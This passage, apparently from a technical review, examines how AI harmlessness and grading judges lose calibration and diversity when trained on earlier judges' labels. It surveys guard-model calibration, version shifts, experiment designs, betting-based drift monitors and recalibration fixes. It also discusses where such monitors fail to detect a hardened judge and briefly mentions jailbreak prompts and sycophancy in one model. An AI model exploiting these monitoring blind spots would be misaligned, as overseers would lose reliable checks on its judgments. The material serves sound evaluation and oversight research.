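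The errors were very large. The paper puts Llama 2's ECE at no more than 0.7 with simple prompts, and the DeepSeek-trained model's was higher. An ECE of 0.7 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 70 percentage points on average. The models were overconfident, but their ECE tended to be lower when they reasoned step by step. The paper is inconsistent about when to recalibrate. Its abstract recommends doing so after every round, but its results favour doing so once at the end.

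The study is weak evidence about recursive training because most of its rounds did not change the model. In those rounds, the same model read its earlier answer and revised it, and seeing that answer may be enough to make a model more confident.

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) examined self-rewarding training, a loop that did retrain the model, using its own best- and worst-ranked answers. When the answers are about equally good, the ranking is nearly random. A hard label nevertheless treats an answer with even a 52% chance of being better as certainly better, so the next model learns a distinction that barely existed.

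To see how arbitrary the rankings were, the researchers had successive versions of a Llama 3 model rank the same five answers to a prompt, then counted how many pairs of answers two versions put in the same order. In standard self-rewarding training, successive versions agreed on 39% of pairs in one comparison and 46% in the next, compared with 50% expected by chance. With Llama 2, average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks fell from 49.4% to 40.1% over two rounds.

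CREAM uses the agreement between versions to soften the labels. If two versions agree on 73% of pairs, the model's preferred answer gets a label of 0.73 instead of 1. With this change, agreement rose to 73% and then 92%, and Llama 2's accuracy ended at 50.5%. This is evidence that overconfident labels caused much of the damage. But CREAM uses one average for all prompts in each round, so clear preferences and near-ties get the same soft label, as they can when a developer clamps labels.

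High agreement between generations does not show good calibration either. The two judges in the ten-item example agree on every verdict, although the later one has become more confident.

### How well calibrated safety classifiers are

Harmlessness judges may be overconfident before any recursive training begins. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the ECE of nine guard models on public safety benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for classifying prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for classifying responses, at 11.4%. Several guards, including WildGuard, gave most of their verdicts on one test set with 90% to 100% confidence.

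The study included three successive versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. Average ECE on prompts fell from 28.5% to 22.9% and then 16.1%, while on responses it rose slightly, from 22.7% to 23.2% and then 24.0%. A new release can therefore become better calibrated on one task and slightly worse on another, so a developer needs to track prompts and responses separately. The comparison does not show whether any version learned from an earlier one's labels.

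These figures measure calibration against the labels supplied with each benchmark. WildGuard's ECE on prompts ranged from 4.4% on one benchmark to 33.8% on a moderation set from OpenAI. Benchmarks follow different policies on borderline content, so some of that error probably reflects WildGuard confidently applying a policy that differs from the benchmark's. ECE also depended on which model wrote the responses. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on responses from a Qwen model and 39.4% on responses from Zephyr. Calibration measured on live traffic can therefore change, as spread can, just because the assistant has changed.

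ECE also does not show whether a guard is overconfident or underconfident. On prompts designed to get around safety training, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% but an F1 score of 92.8%. F1 accounts for both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, and a score that high implies an error rate of at most 13.4%. Overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than the error rate. If Liu and colleagues calculated both figures from the same verdicts, most of the calibration error must have come from underconfidence. Reporting average confidence minus average accuracy alongside ECE would show the direction of the error.

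Guards that start out nearly certain pose the same problem as the model in the self-training experiment, because further hardening hardly changes their raw probabilities. To make such changes easier to see, a developer can fit a temperature to the first judge on half of the anchor set, using individual human verdicts, and then apply it unchanged to every later judge on the other half. With a temperature of 10, a rise in a judge's confidence on a contested item from 0.99 to 0.999 becomes a rise from 0.61 to 0.67.

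## Telling recursive training from other causes

A fall in spread, a lost tail or a rise in confidence shows that a judge has changed, but not why. Preference training, a new base model, a clearer rubric, a different prompt or an easier stream of cases can each cause these changes even if no judge learned from an earlier judge's labels. A developer can rule out some of these causes by rerunning existing judges, but must train new ones to rule out others.

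### Causes that reruns can rule out

Average spread falls when the cases get easier, even if the judge has not changed. Suppose a judge's within-item spread averages 0.24 on contested items and 0.05 on clear ones. If contested items fall from 20% of traffic to 10%, the average drops 22%, from 0.088 to 0.069. Measuring spread on the anchor set rules out this cause because its items never change.

A new prompt, rubric or reasoning mode does affect anchor results. Asking for reasoning first narrowed judges' probabilities, and detailed constitutions made models agree more often, in both cases without retraining. To separate the settings from the judge, the developer can run both judges under both sets of settings. In this invented example, the figures are average within-item spread on contested anchors:

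| | Old settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| New judge | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The spread fell by 0.11, of which the new settings account for 0.09 and the new judge for 0.02. If the new judge had lost spread under only one prompt, the cause would be the combination of judge and prompt.

### What preference training does alone

Preference training can narrow a model's range of responses even when people wrote every example. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) trained models only on human-written responses. One run gave every response to a prompt equal weight, and others gave more weight to the responses people preferred. The preference-weighted models covered the range of human responses less well than the equally weighted one. Assigning the same unequal weights at random also gave lower coverage than equal weighting, so part of the loss came from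 unequal weighting itself. A judge trained on human preferences might therefore lose minority verdicts before any recursive training.

The form of the training loss can also cause narrowing. *ECHO* (2026) describes nine runs of preference training in which a single token came to rank first at most positions in the rejected answers. In seven of them, its share of those positions rose from under 10% to a majority within 100 training steps. Three runs that summed the token scores instead of averaging them did not have this problem. A developer who switched from summing to averaging between generations could see severe narrowing and wrongly blame the labels.

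*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes an experiment on moral judgment in which these causes are hard to separate. A model wrote arguments about dilemmas from classic novels, judged which of them were better, and was trained on those verdicts by reinforcement learning. It became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but flattery and reframing remained a problem. Learning from its own verdicts might explain the decisiveness, but so might reinforcement learning in general, or practice at defending one side. Training a second model for just as long on an outside judge's verdicts would help to tell these explanations apart.

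### An ordinary update that put 93% of scores on one value

Zhang and Yang's version-shift study shows how much can change when a developer replaces a judge with its next release. They compared two versions of a model from each of three families on the same 348 research proposals, which were based on machine-learning conference submissions. Of these, 48 served as anchors, including 12 with no known defects and 12 with defects that human reviewers had identified. They kept the prompt and decoding settings the same and fixed their main tests before collecting the scores.

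They describe a judge's score with a simple model:

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the judge's assessment of a proposal on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight it gives each criterion, b is an offset, and g converts the result into a score on the scale. If only b changes, every proposal's score shifts in the same direction and the order stays the same (a moved origin). If the relative weights in w change, some pairs of proposals swap places (a changed order). If g becomes nearly flat, different proposals get the same score (lost resolution). Each family mainly showed one of these failures.

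| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in mean score on anchors, in standard deviations (SD) | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on other proposals (SD) | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter, possibly zero | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between clean and flawed anchors (SD), old and new | 1.88, 3.17 | 1.00, 3.92 | 0.73, 0.24 |
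| Rank agreement between versions (1 = same order) | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Pairs of proposals that tied | 18% | 26% | 86% |
| Main failure | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |

Gemma's average shift was small because large changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they had rated highest. Hardening would also widen the gap between weak and strong cases, so distinguishing it from improvement requires an outside reference, in this case the reviewers' ratings of soundness. Of the six models tested, the new Gemma agreed best with those ratings, so the wider gap was at least partly an improvement.

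As a judge, the new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments on each. The number of defects it listed separated clean from flawed anchors better than its predecessor's count did. Changing the temperature made little difference, but rewording the prompt raised the standard deviation of its scores from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the old version under the original prompt. On 48 code-review tasks, the same model's scores did not collapse, and only 31% fell on the most common value. A test on one kind of text therefore cannot show whether a judge is reliable in general.

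In a follow-up by Zhang and Yang, another model compared the old and new comments on proposals whose scores had moved by at least a point. Only 16% of Mistral's pairs and 19% of Gemma's made the same substantive assessment, so most of these changes in score came with a change in the stated defects. This complicates the idea that the new Mistral only failed to turn sound assessments into scores. The evidence is weak because no person checked the coding, but the comments may have changed more than their specificity suggests.

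Some of the reordering was noise. When the old Mistral scored the same proposals twice, 38% of its top 30% changed. To allow for this, the researchers had every model score the pool again. Updating the model changed more of the top 30% than rescoring with the same model did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

This experiment had no recursive labelling loop, since neither version of a model learned from the other's scores. The collapse therefore shows that narrowing alone is not enough to identify a cause. It does not rule out that Mistral's developers used AI labels to train the new version, because the scores do not record that.

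A collapse is stronger evidence of recursion if ordinary updates rarely cause one. Zhang and Yang also tested two replacements among models available through an API, and neither collapsed. One collapse in five replacements is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 70%. If recursive training caused such a collapse 80% of the time and other updates 20% of the time, observing one would multiply the odds of recursion by four. If other updates caused it 70% of the time, the odds would barely change.

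### An experiment that isolates the loop

To attribute narrowing to recursion, a developer needs lineages that differ only in where their labels come from. This proposed design combines features of the closest studies:

1. Train every judge from the same starting checkpoint, with the same prompts, number of labels and training steps.
2. Create lineages in which the previous judge supplies 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the labels. Individual people supply the rest, as single verdicts and not as majority votes.
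3. Add a lineage in which the first judge, kept frozen, supplies all the labels in every generation.
4. Continue for at least three generations.
5. Repeat each lineage with at least five random seeds.
6. Score the same anchor set under the same settings after every generation, and choose the main comparison before the first run.

The frozen judge in Step 3 distinguishes the effect of recursion from the ordinary effect of learning from an AI. In the earlier example of five-way voting, a share of 0.40 fell to 0.32, 0.19 and 0.05 over three recursive generations. If the frozen first judge supplied the labels in every generation, the share would stay at 0.32. The two lineages look identical after one generation, so the comparison needs at least two.

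Training models on several different shares of AI labels shows whether narrowing increases with the share. Narrowing need not increase steadily. In the peer-review experiment with matched successors, ratings were more concentrated at a generated share of 33% than at 100%, which a test of only 0% and 100% would have missed. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) also varies the synthetic share, from 0% to 50% over one to three rounds, in models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and measures calibration, among other things.

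Selection needs its own control. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) trained several lineages of one 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for three rounds. In each round, the current model answered the same 160 prompts about financial risk, and the paper kept 80 of the answers for training. It compared rules for choosing the 80, including a control that always kept the answers to the same prompts regardless of content. This control separates the effect of selection from that of retraining. The experiment can't isolate the effect of training on AI-generated data, because every lineage trained only on generated answers.

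The selection rule may determine whether a loop narrows the range of outputs at all. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues prove in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) that, under certain conditions, choosing outputs by several reward functions leads to a stable and varied distribution, while a single fixed reward tends to concentrate the distribution.

Several seeds matter because two judges trained on the same data can differ by chance. With three runs in each of two groups, there are 20 ways to divide the six results, so an exact two-sided test gives p = 0.10 even if every recursive run is narrower than every control. With five runs per group, there are 252 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.008. But a standard test on five runs per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about twice the standard deviation between runs.

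Comparing runs with different random seeds also helps identify the mechanism. Under random sampling, a prompt with evenly split judgments should drift towards "harmful" in some runs and "harmless" in others. A scorer with a fixed preference should push it the same way in every run, and voting should do the same if the starting judge already leans one way.

Repeated runs are rare in research on self-improving AI systems. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that call their systems self-improving, and only 22% evaluated two or more reruns of the full loop. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, four compared an earlier and a later version of the procedure from the same starting points with the same budget.

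A developer who has a lineage but no control can adapt that comparison, which Chen and colleagues call a swap test. The first and latest judges label the same new prompts, and the developer trains identical fresh models on each set of labels. If the model trained on the latest judge's labels is narrower on the anchor set, those labels are passing on the narrowing. The test does not show how the latest judge became narrow.

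### Monitoring a judge that may change without notice

A developer who buys judgments through an API may not know when the judge has changed. If the average score of a chatbot's answers falls, either the chatbot got worse or the judge became stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a monitor that distinguishes these two causes. After every fifth live answer, the current judge also scores an anchor item drawn at random from a set of 200 with fixed human ratings. Changes in the chatbot cannot affect these items, so a shift in the average gap between judge and human ratings means the judge has changed.

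The monitor decides when a shift is large enough by placing imaginary bets. A bettor starts with one unit of wealth and bets that the next gap will be lower than the original judge's average. If g is the gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and g₀ is the original average, then each new score changes the wealth as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(g₀ − g))

The size of the bet, λ, may depend only on earlier results and must be small enough that wealth cannot become negative. A second bettor bets on higher gaps. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair and wealth does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a bettor's wealth ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%. Five rating criteria and two directions make ten bettors, so the chance that any bettor's wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 10%. The developer can therefore check after every score without raising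 that limit.

The usual alternative, which has no such protection, compares a rolling window of recent gaps with the original average and raises an alarm whenever the difference is significant at the 5% level. Each check can give a false alarm, so the chance of at least one grows with repeated checks. In simulations where the judge did not change, this test gave a false alarm in 75% of 1,200-answer streams from a chatbot dataset and in 67% of streams from a dataset of summaries. The betting monitor gave a false alarm in 3% of streams on each dataset.

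Li also tested the monitor on a real switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved average ratings by no more than 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor detected the switch in 97% of chatbot streams and 83% of summary streams. Detection on the chatbot data took a median of 498 live answers, or about 100 anchor scores. When the monitor used only 50 anchors and scored them a quarter as often, it detected the switch in 7% of streams on each dataset.

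The monitor's main weakness in detecting narrowing and hardening is that it tracks the mean gap. In the ten-item example, the average gap between judge and human share is zero for both the first judge and its hardened descendant. The bets stay fair however far the judge hardens, so the guarantee that limits false alarms also limits the chance of detecting the hardening. The monitor also pools all topics, which makes a change confined to one type of harm harder to detect. If people's standards have changed since they rated the anchors, a gap no longer shows that the judge is at fault.

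### A proposed monitor for spread

The same method could monitor spread, because Li's proof requires only that the tracked number is bounded and that its average for the unchanged judge is known. Li did not test the version proposed below.

At regular intervals, the current judge labels a randomly chosen contested anchor twice, in separate runs. Let d be 1 if the verdicts differ and 0 if they match. If the judge calls the item harmful with probability p, the average of d is 2p(1 − p), which is twice the within-item variance. The first judge in the ten-item example would give different verdicts on its contested items 47.5% of the time, so a bettor who expects hardening could use this rule:

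new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(0.475 − d))

With λ set to 1, wealth is multiplied by 1.475 when the verdicts match and by 0.475 when they differ. For an unchanged judge, the average multiplier is 0.525 × 1.475 + 0.475 × 0.475 = 1, so the bet is fair. The hardened judge gives matching verdicts 86% of the time, so wealth would typically reach 20 after about 13 pairs of runs. For an unchanged judge, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. Smaller changes take longer to detect, and if spread fell by only a fifth, even the best λ would need about 165 pairs.

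On a rating scale, d can be the squared difference between two ratings divided by the largest possible squared difference, which keeps it between 0 and 1. On a scale from 1 to 10, ratings of 4 and 7 give 9/81, or about 0.11.

An error in the starting average would be more serious here than in an ordinary test. If the true disagreement rate were 45% and the developer had estimated 47.5%, the test would eventually trigger an alarm even if the judge never changed. Reading token probabilities avoids most of this error. If the API doesn't provide them, the developer can bet only against rates somewhat below the estimate, such as 42.5%, and accept slower detection.

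Like every within-item measure, the spread monitor would miss a reversal, so the developer should also track the distance between the judge's probability and the human share. Monitoring the mean gap, the spread and this distance, each in two directions, takes six bettors. To keep the overall false-alarm limit at 5%, the developer would have to raise the threshold from 20 to 120. In the example, the hardened judge would typically reach the new threshold after about 21 pairs. Like Li's monitor, this monitor can show only that the judge has changed.

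### Agreement among judges with shared ancestry

A judge may also give a narrower range of judgments because it has become more accurate. Agreement from other AI judges does not establish this, since they may share its mistakes if they learned from the same text, the same teacher or one another.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, looked for shared mistakes among 18 models from six families. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers so that they could separate shared mistakes from agreement on correct answers, which models can reach independently. Their first measure is how often two models fail the same question, beyond what its difficulty predicts. If two models each fail 10% of a group of easy questions, they should both fail about 1% by chance. If they both fail 4%, the excess is three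 percentage points. Easy questions count for more because shared failures on them are less expected. The second measure is how often two models choose the same wrong option, after allowing for how likely the other models were to choose it.

On both measures, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 had the strongest dependence. Models from different companies also shared errors. On the second measure, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was as closely linked to GPT-4o as GPT-4o was to its own smaller version. Kuai and colleagues then used three of the models as judges on different questions. A judge's "correct" marks tended to be less reliable for models that shared more of its errors, with rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.52 for the two measures, and 0.44 and 0.46 on a set of mathematics problems.

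The link depends on how the first measure is built. Without the extra weight on easy questions, its correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.29 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.44 to 0.03 on mathematics problems. The practical benefit was also small. Giving less weight to dependent judges raised a panel's accuracy from 84.7% under majority voting to 88.2%, but weighting judges by accuracy alone reached 88.1%.

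Other studies express the problem as a number of effective votes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 were worth 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5 on the main dataset and 2.9 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences.

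Choosing judges from different companies does not reliably solve this. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the correlation was higher within families than across them on one dataset and slightly lower on another. Shared errors are therefore weak evidence of common ancestry, and Kuai and colleagues do not claim to identify their cause.

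Their audit also needs questions with known answers, so a developer could apply it directly only to the clear items in an anchor set. For contested items, a developer could subtract the human share from each judge's probability and check whether two judges differ from people in the same direction. Chance errors in the human share would affect both differences and make unrelated judges look correlated. With 50 raters on an evenly divided item, and two unrelated judges whose probabilities typically miss the true share by 0.10, the apparent correlation would be about 0.33. Calculating the human share from one half of the raters for the first judge and from the other half for the second removes this false correlation.

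To test whether a judge was trained on a suspected teacher's labels, the developer can measure these shared departures before and after a new generation of training. If the new judge has moved closer to the suspected teacher than to comparable unrelated judges, it is more likely to have been trained on that teacher's labels. Shared training data could produce the same result, so training records are better evidence where they exist.

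### From pattern to next test

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Spread falls on live traffic but not on the anchor set | Easier cases, or a change in the assistant being judged | Compare the mix of clear and contested items in old and new traffic |
| The old judge also narrows under the new settings | A new prompt, rubric, temperature or reasoning mode | Restore the old settings one at a time |
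| Most scores fall on one value, but comments still distinguish the items | Lost resolution, as with Mistral-Small 3.2 | Reword the prompt, and ask for direct comparisons between tied items |
| Scores shift in one direction and the order stays the same | A moved origin after an update, or selection by a scorer with a preference | Compare with human labels, and see whether the shift continues in the next generation |
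| Items change order more than they do when one judge scores them twice | A new base model, or new weights on the criteria | Compare the reasons each version gives for the items that moved |
| Contested items harden even in the lineage trained on human labels | Preference training, hard labels or too many training steps | Retrain on the same data with soft labels or fewer passes |
| Hardening appears once and then stops, including with labels from a frozen judge | Learning from an AI teacher, without recursion | Run at least two more generations of both lineages |
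| Hardening grows each generation, but only when each judge learns from the last | Recursive training | Repeat with new seeds and doses, then remove voting or selection |
| Different seeds lose different rare verdicts | Too few labels per item | Increase the number of labels and see whether the losses slow |
| Judges agree more with one another but no more with people | A shared teacher, ancestor or source of data | Test for shared departures from the human labels, using separate halves of the raters |

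## Deciding what to do when the measures move

A developer who finds that a judge has narrowed or hardened has four main options, listed here roughly in order of effort.

| Action | What it can repair | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back the new judge | Nothing, but it keeps faulty labels away from users and out of the next training set | Every fault in the judge |
| Send contested items to people | Individual verdicts on those items | The judge itself, and any contested item that nobody flags |
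| Recalibrate | Scores that are all too high or too low, and wrong confidence on items the judge still tells apart | Lost verdicts and reasons, changed order, and lost distinctions |
| Retrain with different data or a different loss | Potentially any of these faults | Whatever the new training data also lack |

### Holding back the new judge

Zhang and Yang propose a short audit before a new judge scores anything that matters. It takes about 200 calls on a stratified anchor set and asks three questions in order:

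1. Has the judge lost resolution, so that most items get the same score? If so, withhold it.
2. Do items change order more than they do when one version scores them twice? If so, score the old items again with the new judge, because no conversion of the old scores will give the new order.
3. Has only the average moved? If so, calibrate.

They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then froze them and got the matching diagnosis on two later replacements, a small test. The audit would also pass the hardened judge in the ten-item example, because its scores have the same mean, order and number of distinct values as the first judge's. A developer therefore also needs to check within-item spread and distance from the human shares.

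### Sending contested items to people

Human reviewers correct individual decisions and supply new labels for retraining, as long as the developer keeps each person's verdict and not just the majority's. As with the anchor labels, policy specialists are suited to reviewing questions about the written rules, and a broader group is suited to questions of value.

The right items are hard to find because a judge that has become overconfident no longer gives them intermediate probabilities. *Towards Transparent AI Grading* (2025) compared the variety in a model's explanations of its grades with disagreement between human graders. On one science answer, the human graders disagreed, but the model's explanations were so alike that their entropy was zero.

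A second AI judge may not help. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) notes that passing uncertain cases from a cheap model to an expensive judge works on familiar data, but cites evidence that both kinds of model make mistakes on the same items.

*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) instead compares the conclusions and reasoning of several AI agents. Across 600 cases, human disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.75 to 0.78 when the agents' conclusions differed and 0.35 when they reached the same conclusion by different reasoning. When both conclusion and reasoning matched, human disagreement was still 0.64, although there were only 24 such cases. Agents can evidently agree for the same reason even when people are divided.

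A safer approach is to keep the first judge frozen and use its probabilities to choose items for review. In the ten-item example, that judge would still send items 4 to 7 for review. Also reviewing a small random sample of confident verdicts would catch some of the cases the first judge also misses.

### What recalibration can and cannot restore

Recalibration replaces each of a judge's probabilities with a new one, using a rule fitted to human labels. Isotonic regression is more flexible than temperature scaling because it can fit any curve that never decreases, so it can change the probabilities for contested items more than those for clear ones.

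In the ten-item example, an isotonic curve could correct the later judge's probabilities, but no single temperature could. The curve would turn 0.01 into 0.05; 0.05 and 0.10 into 0.40; 0.90 and 0.95 into 0.60; and 0.99 into 0.95. These values match the human shares exactly. This works because the later judge still gives the contested items less extreme probabilities than the clear ones. With real data, the developer would have to fit the curve on one half of the anchor set and test it on the other.

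Suppose the next judge in the lineage gives 0.01 to items 1 to 5 and 0.99 to items 6 to 10. A conversion rule uses only the score, so it must give items 6 and 8 the same new probability, although 60% of people call item 6 harmful and 95% call item 8 harmful. The best-calibrated probability for each group is its average human share, which is 0.19 for items 1 to 5 and 0.81 for items 6 to 10. Using these values would reduce expected calibration error against individual people's verdicts to zero, but the average distance from the human shares would fall only from 0.18 to 0.17. Rescaling cannot restore the distinction between contested and clear items because the scores no longer contain it.

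Rescaling the scores cannot undo a change in the order of the items. Zhang and Yang fitted a single curve between the old and new versions' scores. The curve could correct the mean, but it accounted for less than 8% of the item-by-item variation in how the scores changed.

Information from outside the score can help. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects judges' probabilities separately for different groups of cases. On average, this raised accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points and cut log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, by about 24%. For example, separate correction curves for privacy and threats could turn a score of 0.99 into 0.60 for a privacy request and 0.95 for a threat, but two privacy requests with the same original score would still get the same corrected score.

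The warning against fitting to majority labels applies here too. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) tested nine combinations of model and dataset. In all nine, fitting to majority labels gave probabilities further from the human shares than fitting to the shares themselves. Switching to isotonic regression did not change this. On the language tasks, the temperature fitted to human shares was about two to three and a half times as high as the one fitted to majority labels. The language models were small, with at most 340 million parameters, but anyone calibrating a larger judge could make the same mistake.

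### Recalibrating without new labels

In their five-round question-answering experiment, Sumit and colleagues tested a way to recalibrate the model without new labels. They calibrated the original model and recorded the average entropy of its answers. After each round of self-training, they chose the temperature that returned the new model's average entropy to that level.

The method worked almost as well as fitting a new temperature to correct answers. The calibration errors from the two approaches were within 0.010 of each other for every training method except one that was run only once. In one test on a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, the calibration error was 0.247 with an outdated temperature, 0.057 after matching the entropy, and 0.059 after fitting a temperature to correct answers.

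Entropy matching assumes that the first judge was well calibrated. If it was overconfident, the method restores that overconfidence. For contested harmlessness items, the developer would need to calibrate the first judge against the share of human raters who chose each answer.

Entropy matching also assumes that the mix of cases has not changed. Easier cases lower both average entropy and average spread, even if the judge is the same. Entropy matching would then raise the temperature and make a well-calibrated judge underconfident. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that after a change of task, a judge can keep ranking answers correctly while its probabilities become unusable. Matching entropy on the frozen anchor set avoids the effect of a changed mix, but the resulting temperature may not suit live traffic that differs from the anchor set.

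Even with the same items, rescaling restores only the average entropy. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) proves that a higher temperature increases the entropy of a model's prediction on any input, so rescaling also lowers the judge's confidence on the clear items. A temperature of 1.97 would return the hardened judge's average entropy to 0.56 bits. Its confidence would then be 0.91 on the clear items, where 95% of people agree, and 0.75 to 0.82 on the contested ones, where 60% do.

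### Retraining with different data or a different loss

When a judge has lost a verdict, a reason or a distinction, the developer has to restore the missing information. Fresh human labels are the obvious source, and accumulating them is safer than replacing them with machine labels. Restarting from an early judge is also sensible, because in the peer-review experiment the lineage already exposed to generated reviews narrowed more when it was exposed to them again.

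Changing the loss adds no human information, but it can slow further damage. Sumit and colleagues compared several changes to their training loop:

- *Single-pass training* fits each generated answer once instead of twice.
- *Truncated cross-entropy* ignores tokens that the model already predicts with a probability above 0.9.
- An *entropy bonus* rewards the model for spreading its probability over more options.
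- *Focal loss* gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently.
- *Two samples per prompt* trains the model on two of its own answers to each question, without cutting off unlikely words.
- *Reference data* replaces half of the generated answers with the dataset's correct answers.

The table shows averages over three runs after five rounds. Confidence minus accuracy again uses the temperature fitted to the original model.

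| Training method | AUROC | Confidence minus accuracy | Accuracy on the most confident fifth | Calibration error after entropy matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.711 | About 0 | 86.7% | – |
| Standard self-training | 0.704 | +0.049 | 80.0% | 0.090 |
| Single-pass training | 0.727 | −0.017 | 84.4% | 0.080 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.714 | −0.019 | 83.1% | 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.715 | 0.000 | 83.1% | 0.083 |
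| Focal loss | 0.742 | −0.132 | 90.8% | 0.094 |
| Two samples per prompt | 0.742 | −0.069 | 88.3% | 0.089 |
| 50% reference data | 0.720 | −0.190 | 88.1% | 0.074 |

Single-pass training, truncated cross-entropy and the entropy bonus kept overall confidence near its calibrated starting level, but none significantly improved AUROC over standard self-training. Focal loss and two samples per prompt did so, but made the model underconfident. Accuracy stayed between 56% and 57% under every method in the table.

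Focal loss causes predictable underconfidence. It multiplies the usual penalty by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability given to the label and γ sets how strongly the loss discounts confident predictions. With γ = 2, a judge minimizes its expected loss by giving a probability of 0.75 to an item that 95% of people call harmful, and 0.54 to one that 60% call harmful. The items keep their ranking, so recalibration can correct the probabilities. Sumit and colleagues combined focal loss with entropy matching and got an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.699 for standard self-training with the same correction. The calibration error was about the same.

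Adding reference data is a common defence against model collapse, but it caused the most underconfidence in the table. Raw calibration error hid this because it improved by 0.072, as it would after any change that made this model less confident. Entropy matching then lowered the error to 0.074, the lowest in the table, so the underconfidence is a reason to recalibrate after adding reference data, not to leave the data out. Individual human verdicts might have a different effect from answer keys on contested items, because the verdicts disagree.

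Keeping only the half of the answers that the model was most confident about left it overconfident by 0.046, while keeping a random half left it at −0.003. The filtered version had only one run, but a developer who discards a judge's uncertain labels should expect a similar shift towards overconfidence.

The study's gains were small, its p-values did not account for the many comparisons, and it could not separate the benefit of focal loss from the benefit of training less. It also did not test any of these methods on a harmlessness judge.

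### Testing whether added randomness is restored diversity

A developer can easily restore a judge's average spread without restoring anything useful. Suppose the developer makes the hardened judge ignore the prompt 24% of the time and flip a coin instead. Its average within-item variance returns to 0.124, the first judge's value, but it now calls an obviously harmless prompt harmful about 13% of the time, up from 1%.

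| | Confidence on clear items | Confidence on contested items | Average distance from human shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 |
| First judge | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Later judge | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Later judge after entropy matching | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Later judge with 24% coin flips | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

If a model's uncertainty is restored, it should appear on the items where people disagree. Some models already show this pattern. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often on questions where the three human annotators agreed less.

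Looking only at contested items is not enough. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) explains that a model that answers close to 0.5 everywhere scores well on them regardless of their content. The paper adds two checks that a constant 0.5 fails: the rank correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement across all items, and calibration against the human votes. Coin flips and temperature scaling don't change the ranking of two-verdict items, so the rank correlation can't detect them, and the developer must also compare confidence on clear and contested items separately.

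Ho and colleagues used steering to try to restore variety in the reviewer model they had trained entirely on generated reviews. For each of 500 papers outside the test set, they fed the model an official review and one of its own, and recorded its activations for both. They averaged the differences between the two to get a direction from generated reviews towards official ones. While the model wrote new reviews, they added a quarter of that average difference to the activations in its last layer.

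With steering, rating entropy rose from 2.184 to 2.201 bits, recovering about 13% of the loss relative to the reviewer trained only on official reviews. Spread across papers rose from 0.579 to 0.585, recovering about a fifth of its loss, and exact agreement with official ratings rose from 72.5% to 73.4%. But the distance between reviews of the same paper fell from 0.142 to 0.132, further below the official-only reviewer's 0.159. Steering adds the same direction every time, which may make repeated reviews of a paper more alike. The same pattern appeared in a second reviewer, trained on official reviews from more years, where rating entropy rose from 2.13 to 2.18 and same-paper distance fell from 0.152 to 0.148. An auditor who measured only the pooled ratings would have counted the changes in both reviewers as recoveries.

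**Attention dropout.** In *Dropouts in Confidence*, the closest test on moral judgments, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025) found a similar result. They gave 32 open models dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. As the models answered, the researchers randomly switched off 5% or 10% of the attention weights, which control how much each word influences the others.

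Pooled entropy and its between-item part both rose, but average within-item entropy barely changed (p = 1.0 after correction). On average, the models had not become less certain about individual dilemmas. They only chose "Case 1" and "Case 2" more evenly overall. Dropout might simply have weakened a tendency to favour one position.

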